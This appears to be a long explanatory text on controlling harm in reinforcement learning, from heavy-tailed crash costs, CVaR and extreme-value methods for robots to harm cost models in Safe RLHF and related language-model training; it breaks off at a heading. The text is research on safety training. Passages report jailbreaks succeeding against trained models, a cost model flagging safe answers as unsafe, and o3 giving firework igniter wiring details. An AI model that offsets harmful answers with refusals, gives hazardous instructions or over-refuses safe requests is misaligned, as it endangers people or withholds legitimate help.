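At a tail index of 1 or below, the average harm is infinite. The penalised score J − λJc is then minus infinity for every driving style with any chance of a crash, however small λ is. Careful and reckless driving therefore get the same score, and leaving the van parked gets a higher one. A budget for average harm doesn't help either, because no moving van could meet it.

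Even a finite average can be nearly impossible to measure. With a tail index of 1.1, the worst 0.1% of crashes account for 53% of the average. A test that records 1,000 crashes has a 37% chance of including none that bad. In that case, its average will be about 5 instead of the true 11. If the test includes one enormous crash, its average can be far too high. More data helps only slowly, because the worst one in a million crashes still account for 28% of the average.

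Ordinary van crashes probably aren't this extreme, since a van can hit only a limited number of people. Harms that spread are more likely to be this extreme, such as an infection or a software fault that affects every van in a fleet at once.

### Clipping the worst cases

Engineers often clip extreme rewards and costs because large values make neural networks hard to train. Clipping at 100 also makes every average in the table finite. It removes 7% of the average when the tail index is 1.5, a small loss in exchange for stable training, but 57% when the index is 1.1.

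The designer could make up for the lost 57% by multiplying λ by 2.3. The average penalty would then be right, but the penalty would be 2.3 times too large for scraped bumpers and still far too small for the worst crashes. The van would also have no incentive to brake before hitting a crowd if the crash would score above 100 with or without braking.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about infinite averages that he called the dismal theorem. Under his assumptions, people today should give up an infinite amount to provide one extra unit of consumption in a future that might include a climate catastrophe.

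Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. In the model Weitzman used, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) times as much as it is today, because people need it more when they are poor. With η = 2, the unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth and a million times as much at a thousandth. Suppose those outcomes have probabilities p, p/16 and p/81, and in general consumption falls to 10^(−k) of today's level with probability p/k⁴ for each positive whole number k. Multiplying the first three values by their probabilities gives 100p, 625p and about 12,300p. These products keep growing, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite however small p is.

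The probabilities shrink this slowly because people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve with a known spread, extreme losses would be rare enough for the average to be finite. Allowing for the possibility that the spread is larger than estimated makes the tails much thicker, and no finite amount of data removes the problem.

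Critics mostly attacked the assumption about value. William Nordhaus pointed out that it makes the loss unlimited as consumption approaches zero, which implies that people should give up almost everything to avoid even a minute chance of ruin. People don't do this for asteroids or other remote dangers. Robert Pindyck argued that the value of an extra unit of consumption must have some upper limit, and that with such a limit, a thick tail no longer automatically justifies more spending than a thin one.

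The critics are right that harm has a limit, if only because the number of people is finite, but the average then depends on where that limit is set. If crash severity had a tail index of 0.8, the average would be 8.6 with a cap of 100, 75 with a cap of a million and 474 with a cap of eight billion. Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, and his result grew without limit as that value rose. He concluded that cost-benefit results can depend heavily on assumptions about extremes that nobody can check, not that society should spend everything on preventing climate change.

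A designer who caps a heavy-tailed harm should choose the cap as carefully as the penalty weight λ. A cap that an engineer picked for numerical stability could change the average penalty more than switching between any two plausible values of λ.

### Penalising the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, it is the average harm in the ten most harmful episodes. A designer can limit CVaR instead of the mean harm.

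To use CVaR in training, an algorithm has to know which episodes belong to the worst fraction, and this changes as the policy improves. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula that avoids sorting the episodes:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, C − t)]/α }

Here C is the total cost of an episode and t is a trial threshold. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also cuts the excess of every episode above t by the same amount, which lowers the second term by P(C > t)/α times that amount. The two effects cancel when a fraction α of episodes lies above t. The formula then gives t plus the average excess over t in those episodes, which equals the average cost of those episodes.

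For the policy with ten bad episodes in 100 and α = 0.05, thresholds of 0, 50, 100 and 150 give 200, 150, 100 and 150 respectively. The minimum of 100 is correct because each of the worst five episodes has a harm of 100.

Subtracting λ times this formula from the return gives a penalised objective:

J(π) − λ(t + E[max(0, C − t)]/α)

For a fixed t, this is an ordinary expected penalty that applies only to harm above t, at a rate of λ/α per unit. With λ = 2 and α = 0.1, a trip that ends 5 points above the threshold receives a penalty of 100. The usual training loop for a learned λ must now adjust λ according to CVaR instead of the mean. It must also adjust t, raising it if more than a fraction α of recent episodes exceeded it and lowering it if fewer did.

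The policy also has to observe how much harm it has already done in the episode, as in Sauté RL, or it can't predict when the higher penalty will apply.

CVaR is infinite whenever the mean is. The minimizing threshold t is always finite, so a designer could limit t instead, but then it wouldn't matter whether the trips above t killed one person or a thousand.

CVaR also gives no more information than the mean when the harm is rarer than α. Suppose one episode in 100 causes 1,000 units of harm and the rest cause none. The mean is 10 and the worst 10% average 100, the same as for the policy with ten episodes at 100, so a limit on the worst 10% can't distinguish the two policies. If deaths happen on fewer than one trip in a million, limiting average deaths over the worst 10% of trips is the same as limiting the overall average to a tenth of that limit.

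A designer who cares about rarer events needs a smaller α, which leaves fewer episodes to learn from. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error in CVaR. For the same typical error in predicting the cost distribution, the bound grows in proportion to 1/√α, so going from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% multiplies it by ten. Hou and colleagues note that training updates based on sampled worst cases also get noisier as α shrinks.

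### A bell curve for harm

One way round the shortage of bad episodes is to assume a shape for the whole distribution. Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *WCSAC* (2021), train a network to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of future harm for each action. They then treat harm as if it followed a bell curve, for which

CVaR = μ + kσ

where k is about 1.76 for the worst 10% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. *GIN* (2022), a study of automated driving, writes the resulting objective as predicted reward minus a weight times this CVaR, so the method is a penalised reward with a different measure of harm.

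The formula takes little computation, and every episode contributes to μ and σ, including the harmless ones. But it assumes that harm follows a bell curve, which it rarely does. For the policy with ten bad episodes in 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the formula estimates the average harm in the worst 10% of episodes as 63 instead of 100. It can also overestimate. If half of all episodes have a harm of 100 and the rest have none, it gives 138, which is more than the harm in any episode.

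For heavy tails, the error is larger for rarer events. The table uses a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2.5, which is mild compared with the earlier examples, and the formula uses that distribution's correct mean and standard deviation.

| Worst fraction | True average | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 26.4 | 6.7 |

The formula understates the worst 0.1% of cases by a factor of four, but a designer who checked it only on the worst 10% would find it nearly perfect. If the tail index is 2 or below, the true standard deviation is infinite, so there is no finite value for the network to learn.

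*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which uses the same approximation for simulated driving, argues that the thin tail matters little there because no loss can exceed the penalty for a collision. This is a fair defence in the simulator, but the limit exists because the designer gave collisions a fixed penalty, which is a form of clipping.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the bell-curve version may underestimate harm. They add a version whose network predicts a set of quantiles, the levels that harm stays below with given probabilities. This version assumes no particular shape for the distribution of harm, and they report that it controls risk well in complex tasks. It still has to learn the highest quantiles from the few episodes that reach them.

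Tetteh and Fleming tested their own implementation of the bell-curve version on four simulated robots, with three training runs each and a budget of 25. Harm in the worst 10% of episodes averaged 0 on one robot and 4.5 on another, though the second earned a return of −683. On the other two, it exceeded the budget, averaging 34 and 180. The bell curve may not be the only cause, because Tetteh and Fleming used the same penalty weight of 5 for all four robots but chose a separate weight for each task when testing their own method.

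### Fitting a curve to the extremes

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a better-founded shape. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If y is the excess over the threshold, then

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ now sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. With ξ below 0, harm has an upper limit. At 0 the tail falls off exponentially, and above 0 it is a Pareto tail with index 1/ξ. The average is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

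Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this curve to add a safety margin to a budget. At each round their algorithm, EVO, collects the episodes whose cost exceeds the current mean and fits ξ and σ to the excesses. From the fitted curve it calculates a high quantile of the excess, and it requires

mean cost + quantile of the excess ≤ d

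For example, suppose the mean is 10 and 40% of episodes exceed it. The algorithm needs to find the level that only 5% of all episodes exceed, or one in eight of those above the mean. With σ = 4 and ξ = 0.5, that level is (4/0.5) × (8^0.5 − 1) = 14.6 above the mean, for a total of 24.6, just inside a budget of 25. With ξ = 1, it would be 28 above the mean. The total of 38 would exceed the budget, and the policy would have to become safer even though its mean hadn't changed.

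EVO also compensates for scarce data by replaying extreme episodes more often during training and by reusing episodes from earlier policies, reweighted by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions.

Gao and colleagues compared EVO with four other methods on eight simulated tasks, with six training runs per method and a budget of 25. They report that EVO reached the permitted range quickly and stayed there, with returns similar to those of Constrained Policy Optimization, which exceeded the budget on some tasks. When they replaced the fitted margin with a constant one, the policies still stayed within the budget but had lower returns. Fitting the curve took under ten seconds in a training run of about 12 hours.

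Their main graphs show average cost, though, an odd measure for a method designed to control extremes. They also score each method by dividing its return by the share of episodes over budget, and EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks. On the four tasks that limit a robot's speed, its lead over Sauté RL was small or absent. The scores are normalised, so they don't show how many episodes exceeded the budget or by how much.

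EVO also has less theoretical support than it appears to. In theory, the generalised Pareto curve is a good approximation above a high threshold, but EVO sets its threshold at the mean. Gao and colleagues found that the curve fit their data better than a bell curve did, but they accept that it may fit poorly when extreme values aren't much larger than normal ones.

### Training for market jumps

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses the same family of curves to estimate CVaR itself. An earlier version of this approach had to recalculate the risk once for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical for a neural network. The new paper makes the estimate differentiable, so training can adjust all the parameters at once.

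In their main test, a trader has sold an option that pays the buyer the amount by which a share's final price exceeds 140. The share starts at 100 and its price occasionally jumps. The trader can buy or sell shares on each of 63 days to offset losses on the option. The objective is to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses.

The smallest training set has 50,000 simulated price paths, so only 50 losses fall in that worst 0.1%, and the usual estimate averages those 50. The new method fits a curve to the losses above a threshold between the 80th and 99th percentiles, which gives it 500 to 10,000 losses to use. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, it returns to the usual estimate.

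Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the trained policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme ones chosen from the 0.1% with the largest payments to the buyer. A negative loss is a gain.

| Loss | Ordinary paths, usual estimate | Ordinary paths, fitted curve | Extreme paths, usual estimate | Extreme paths, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
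| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two policies are nearly the same on ordinary paths, but the fitted curve cuts the mean loss by 43% on extreme paths. The advantage also appeared with training sets of 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths.

It is less clear that the method reduced overall risk. Both methods were trained to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted curve made early training faster and steadier, but both methods ended with similar averages. The paths with the largest payments to the buyer may not be the ones with the trader's largest losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the extreme-path result as an equal reduction in risk across the whole market.

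The method also can't recognise the heaviest tails. It estimates the shape from the mean m and variance v of the excesses, as

ξ = ½(1 − m²/v)

This is below ½ for any data, so the fitted tail index is always above 2. Crash severities with an index of 1.5 or 1.1 would look milder than they are, however many crashes the designer recorded. The tests didn't reveal this weakness because they used an artificial loss with an index of 2.5 and a market whose jumps have thinner tails than any Pareto distribution.

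### Extrapolating beyond the data

A fitted curve assigns probabilities to harms worse than any in the data. How far a designer can trust those probabilities depends partly on sample size. The standard error of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. If the true ξ is 0.5 and a designer has 20 excesses, the 95% range runs from about −0.16 to 1.16. With that range, the data could not rule out either an upper limit on the harm or an infinite average.

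Gao and colleagues found that EVO stayed within its budget with as few as 10 samples on one task and just over 20 on another. The curve may still have been inaccurate, because any positive margin lowers the average cost and can make the policy safer even when the estimate of the tail is poor.

With 500 excesses, the range for ξ narrows to between 0.37 and 0.63, which is still too wide for estimating rare events. Suppose the excesses come from trips above 10 points of harm in a test of 5,000 trips, and σ is 5. The level of harm that one trip in 10,000 exceeds would be about 170 points if ξ is 0.37, 320 if it is 0.5 and 620 if it is 0.63. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly four, even though the event is only half as common as the worst trip in the test.

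A deeper problem, which more data doesn't fix, is that worse harms may have different causes. Extrapolating from moderate floods to large ones is reasonable if more of the same rain produces both. But a van's scrapes come from misjudged gaps at low speed. They provide little information about how often a sensor failure would send it into a crowd, and none about a faulty update that disabled the brakes on every van in the fleet. Training also changes the policy, so it can change which accidents happen.

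Averaging the worst observed cases instead of extrapolating also assumes something about the tail, namely that nothing worse than the sample can happen. That is usually less plausible than a fitted curve. Extrapolation therefore seems justified for setting a margin when the larger harms have the same causes as the smaller ones and the designer tests a range of values for ξ. It isn't a sound way to set the penalty for a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred.

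A simulator can sometimes supply the missing cases. Pérez Mendoza and Godin collected their 3,000 extreme paths by simulating until they had enough and discarding the rest, which takes about three million paths on average. This works only if the simulator includes the causes of the extreme events and gives them realistic probabilities.

Hou and colleagues instead try to make the policy cautious where data are thin. They train five networks to predict the same future cost from different random selections of the data, and add a penalty that grows as the predictions diverge. When they deleted one region of the data and retrained the networks, disagreement identified the missing region better than in a control test that deleted the same amount of data. But the networks can all agree and be wrong, and the penalty has no effect when the learned weight on average cost is zero. Hou and colleagues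 say that the penalty does not guarantee safety.

### Trying to control the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming measured how well five standard methods control worst cases. They trained policies on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, in which a small robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The harm budget was 25 per episode, and they tested each trained policy on 100 episodes. All five methods limit average harm, and the three with "Lagrangian" in their names do so with a learned penalty weight.

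| Task | Method | Worst 10% ÷ budget | Worst 10% | Mean cost | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.4 | 110 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 116 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 5.4 | 134 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | Constrained Policy Optimization | 5.6 | 139 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 9.2 | 229 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
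| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 9.8 | 246 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.1 | 353 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.0 | 350 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 18.2 | 455 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

Harm in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Each row is based on one to four training runs, and the 18.2 comes from a single run, so more runs could change the exact numbers considerably.

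Of these policies, only Constrained Policy Optimization kept its average cost within the budget, and it earned little reward. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the methods failed to control average cost, which was their goal, than that a low average cost can hide very bad episodes. A later test on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box, shows this second problem more clearly. SAC-Lagrangian's cost averaged 8 across all episodes but 76 across the worst tenth.

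Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring harm in the worst episodes within budget on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They made 38 training runs, one for each setting, using four kinds of method. These adjusted the penalty on harm according to the worst recent episodes, predicted the tail of future harm for each action, let the policy observe its remaining harm budget, or tried to keep the policy out of states from which harm was unavoidable. On PointGoal1, stricter settings drove the return towards zero, while harm in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, they tried two of the four kinds of method. Both produced almost no return at any setting, and harm in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 200 to 420.

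These results may be compatible with Gao and colleagues' success on PointGoal1, since Gao's team trained for ten million steps, ten times as long, and mainly reported average cost. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test EVO, so nobody has shown whether longer training or a fitted tail would bring the worst episodes within budget on this task.

Controlling the worst episodes was much easier with walking and running robots, which incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained them with a method called OQ-SAC, which penalises the average of the worst quarter of predicted costs at a fixed price. Each cell gives the return, then the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes:

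| Robot | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 |

OQ-SAC stayed within the budget of 25 on every run for three of the robots. On Walker2d it did so in four of five runs, and the fifth came to 28.3. The remaining figures in the table come from three runs each.

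The tail penalty may not be the reason OQ-SAC was safe, however. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised mean predicted cost was just as safe. SAC-Lagrangian also became safe on both robots when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a stricter budget for average cost, 10 for one and 5 for the other, though they ran each setting only once. Since cost is never negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the mean, so a mean of 2.5 would guarantee that the worst tenth averages no more than 25. A tighter budget for average cost is easier to implement than any of the tail methods, so a designer could reasonably try it first.

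Tetteh and Fleming think the two kinds of task differ in how often an episode can be both safe and productive. OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah stayed within budget in every test episode and still ran well. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe with a high return. A robot can meet a speed limit by slowing down slightly, but when hazards are dense it may have to pass close to them to reach its goal.

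They tested this by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. As the hazards increased from one to four to eight, the return stayed near 27, but the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 7 and the worst tenth reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit the pattern, because the robot earned nothing and stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, yet its worst tenth reached 116. No setting was safe, and methods succeeded only on walking and running tasks, so something else about those tasks might explain the difference.

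If the explanation is right, then before tuning any penalty, a delivery company could count how many of its vans' test trips finish the delivery within the harm budget. On a street where almost none do, raising the penalty will mostly stop the deliveries, so the company would do better to improve the vans' sensors or choose another route.

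## Harm scores learned from human judgement in language models

A delivery company can count the test trips that end in a collision, but it can't count the harm in its customer chatbot's answers the same way, because that harm depends on what an answer tells people and what they might do with it. Developers of language models therefore ask people to judge a sample of answers, and train a second network, the cost model, to predict those judgements. During training, the language model is the policy, each answer it gives is an action, and the cost model's prediction is the cost of that action.

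### From comparisons to scores

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is worse than to rate harm on a scale. The standard way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If C(A) and C(B) are the costs of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a rater judges A more harmful) = 1/(1 + e^(C(B) − C(A)))

If two answers have the same cost, raters split evenly between them. If the costs differ by 1, 73% of raters pick A, and if they differ by 3, 95% do. Training adjusts the cost model to make the raters' actual judgements as probable as possible.

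Comparisons alone don't determine which cost counts as zero. Adding 5 to the costs of both answers doesn't change the gap between them, so every predicted judgement stays the same. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ between prompts. A bread recipe could then have a higher cost than instructions for a bomb, and a limit on average cost would not be a meaningful limit on harm.

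Comparisons don't supply a unit of harm either, because the gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably raters agree on their order. Suppose 99% of raters find a rude answer worse than a polite one, while only 60% correctly pick the deadlier of two poisoning guides. The gap is 4.6 for the rude and polite answers and 0.4 for the guides, even if the deadlier guide would kill twice as many people as the other. More careful raters would widen the second gap without any change in the harm.

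To set the zero, developers also ask raters to label each answer safe or unsafe. The cost model treats an unsafe label as a comparison that the answer lost against an imaginary borderline answer with a cost of 0, so

P(a rater calls A unsafe) = 1/(1 + e^(−C(A)))

The cost is now positive when more than half of raters would call the answer unsafe. It still measures agreement among raters. A cost of 3 means about 95% of them would call the answer unsafe, whether it contains a slur or a recipe for nerve gas.

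### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model on one score for overall quality. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split that score in two. Their example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is the more helpful one and a refusal is the less harmful one, so a rater who has to pick a single winner must first decide how to trade one against the other. Their method has five steps:

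1. Crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. They compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
3. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harm comparisons and the labels train the cost model.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost within a budget.
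5. Researchers search for prompts that still produce harmful answers, add them to the data and start again.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers labelled 53% of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Ratings from head-to-head comparisons imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3 to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

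Raters also agreed with each other more often when they answered the two questions separately, on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% of single overall preferences. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less on harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset of the same kind, likewise reports no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and safety labels.

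Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so step 4 limits only the average. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, so a model can offset a harmful answer by refusing more emphatically elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee even the average, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability.

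Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but worse than the multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same best policy. The difference could come from the gaps between the weights they tried, or from training that stops well short of the best policy, in which case how the weight changes during training also matters.

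### Training without a separate cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model, which takes a lot of memory. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents a method that needs only two models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons.

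DPO relies on a known formula. Let π₀ be the starting model, and let β be the weight on staying close to it. The policy π that best trades reward against closeness satisfies

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

for every answer y to a given prompt. The constant cancels when raters compare two answers, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model.

Du and colleagues first use DPO to train a model πᵣ on helpfulness alone. The second model, π, should be the best policy for the penalised reward r − λc. Writing the formula for both models and subtracting gives

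c(y) = (β/λ) log(πᵣ(y)/π(y)) + a constant

An answer's harm score is therefore reflected in how much less likely the second model is to give it than the first was. Du and colleagues put this expression for the score into the Bradley–Terry formula and train π on the harm comparisons. When λ is twice β, each extra unit of harm score makes an answer about one-seventh as likely.

Their full algorithm adjusts λ over many rounds and asks people to label new answers in each one. They prove that its excess cost approaches zero given enough rounds, labels and varied data. Because live labels are expensive, they test two cheaper versions. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2, then adjusts λ using a cost model that Dai and colleagues released.

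Alpaca-7B was trained on the dataset from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which has separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions beat all six rival models. On held-out prompts from the training dataset, the versions with λ between 2 and 4 beat most rivals but not Beaver-v3. Adjusting λ for less than an hour improved the λ = 2 model considerably. Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models judged these tests, and they may favour models trained on similar scores, such as Beaver-v3 and the version that adjusts λ.

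### The case for a fixed penalty

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) propose replacing both the cost model and the multiplier. They argue that comparisons can outweigh the labels in training the cost model, since five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and a second answer is also safe but slightly worse. If the comparisons get twice as much weight as the labels, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about +0.1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe.

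This example doesn't match the formula that Dai and colleagues published. In their formula, each comparison includes the labels of both answers, so the labels count as often as the comparisons. With equal weights, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and zero, so the answer still counts as safe.

Their measurements are more persuasive. One prompt asks how a character in a book could realistically pick a lock, and the answer suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, apparently because of the words "lock" and "lockpick". Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the cost model classified only 94 as safe. That is hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured for safety labels, though the new test included jailbreaks, prompts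 that disguise a harmful request.

Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. It passed 786 of the same 1,000 answers, and the experts judged 72 of those unsafe. Dai and colleagues had also tried a plain safety classifier as the cost, but it reduced harm much less than their combined model. The training data may therefore matter more than the choice between labels and comparisons.

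In place of the multiplier, Pandit and colleagues maximise

J(π) − λ max(0, Jc(π) − d)

with a fixed λ. If no reward is larger than R in size, they prove that λ = R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the budget. The proof assumes that the best policy within the budget earns at least zero on average. If rewards can be negative, the safe value is 2R/ε. With R = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be 100 or 200.

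In practice they choose λ by trying several values, including 30. In this example, a λ of 30 would guarantee an excess of no more than a third, on a cost scale of only 0 to 1. The guarantee also covers only the average, as they acknowledge, and not each individual answer.

Over 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new model to Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with each tie counted as half a win. On 120 new jailbreaks, the new cost model rated 106 of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together and leave separating their effects to future work, so these results can't show which change helped.

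One experiment compared a fixed penalty weight (λ) of 30 with one that varied between 3 and 10. The fixed weight kept all answers within the safe range, while many jailbreaks succeeded against the varying one. But 30 is at least three times as large as any value the varying weight took, so the test mostly compares a heavy penalty with a light one. The heavy penalty also made many answers much less helpful.

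This fixed penalty applies only to the excess over a budget, so it avoids Ramirez and colleagues' criticism of ordinary fixed penalties, and it can't oscillate as a multiplier can. But if training estimates the average harm score from small batches of answers, some batches will exceed the budget by chance even when the policy is within it. The penalty then pushes the policy further below the budget, and a larger λ pushes harder. This may be one reason for the lost helpfulness. A multiplier reacts less to the same noise because each batch changes it only slightly. On current evidence, improving the harm scores looks more promising than changing the penalty formula.

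### Limiting the whole distribution of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, keep the multiplier but change what it limits. Their method, RAD, sorts the harm scores of the model's answers from lowest to highest, does the same for the model before reinforcement learning, and compares the two lists position by position. Ideally, the model being trained has a lower score at every position, so that its worst answers improve as well as its typical ones.

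The limit in RAD is weaker than this ideal. It requires the average improvement to reach a target κ, but counts positions where the cost went up as zero. Suppose the original costs are −4, −1, 1 and 4, and the new ones are −9, −1, 1 and 6. The average improvement is then 1.25, which meets a target of 1, although the worst answer has become worse. The average cost fell by only 0.75, so a limit that required it to fall by 1 would reject this policy. Any policy that passes the limit on the average also passes RAD's, so the basic version of RAD is looser. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only if no position gets worse, and they report that worsened positions typically become rare by the end of training.

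RAD becomes stricter about bad answers when it gives more weight to high-cost positions. A version that counts only the worst fraction of answers, as conditional value at risk does, would reject the policy above. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the BeaverTails data with seven weightings, running each three times. They compared the results with those of Safe RLHF. For ordinary test prompts, they measured safety with the cost model from training. For HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from outside the training data, they used another language model to judge which answer was less harmful.

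| Weight on each position | Safe answers | HarmBench: won against Safe RLHF | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, for comparison | 93% | | | |
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| One position only | 88% | 40% | 29% | 32% |
| Rising steadily | 94% | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| Worst fraction only | 97% | 29% | 47% | 25% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30% | 49% | 21% |
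| Wang (a formula from insurance) | 96% | 25% | 50% | 26% |

With equal weights, RAD was no safer than Safe RLHF, as the looser limit would suggest. The weightings that emphasise bad answers did slightly better on the test prompts, and most also won more often than they lost on HarmBench. Of these, the exponential and power versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The version that counts only the worst fraction had the highest share of safe answers but was less helpful.

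### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a different way of scoring harm, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. For example, o3 gave full wiring details for a firework igniter when asked in neutral, technical language, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

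The new reward depends on the answer instead. One model scores its safety s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between. Another scores its helpfulness h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The reward is the product,

h × s

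If the harm score is 1 − s, the reward hs can be written as h − h(1 − s), so the penalty per unit of harm equals the answer's helpfulness, h. The same harm score therefore lowers the reward more for a useful answer than for a useless one, which makes sense for instructions that only work if they are accurate.

The product of h and s still allows trade-offs. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 earns 0.54, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.5. A model that is perfectly helpful but commits a severe violation one time in ten averages 0.9, more than the 0.8 earned by a model that is always safe with h = 0.8. Because the reward never falls below zero, a severe violation scores the same as a compliant but completely unhelpful answer. The penalty for a violation therefore can't exceed the reward for one good answer, however many people the violation could kill.

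Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, the model trained with the new method was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the others. Its helpfulness on malicious prompts was more than one point higher on a four-point scale, mainly because its responses included explanations and suggested alternatives.

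Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 43% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this difference can't all be attributed to the reward.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions in the controlled comparison. They rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's answers more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. The new method also produced a third fewer clearly unsafe answers than refusal training.

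### Training finds the errors in a score

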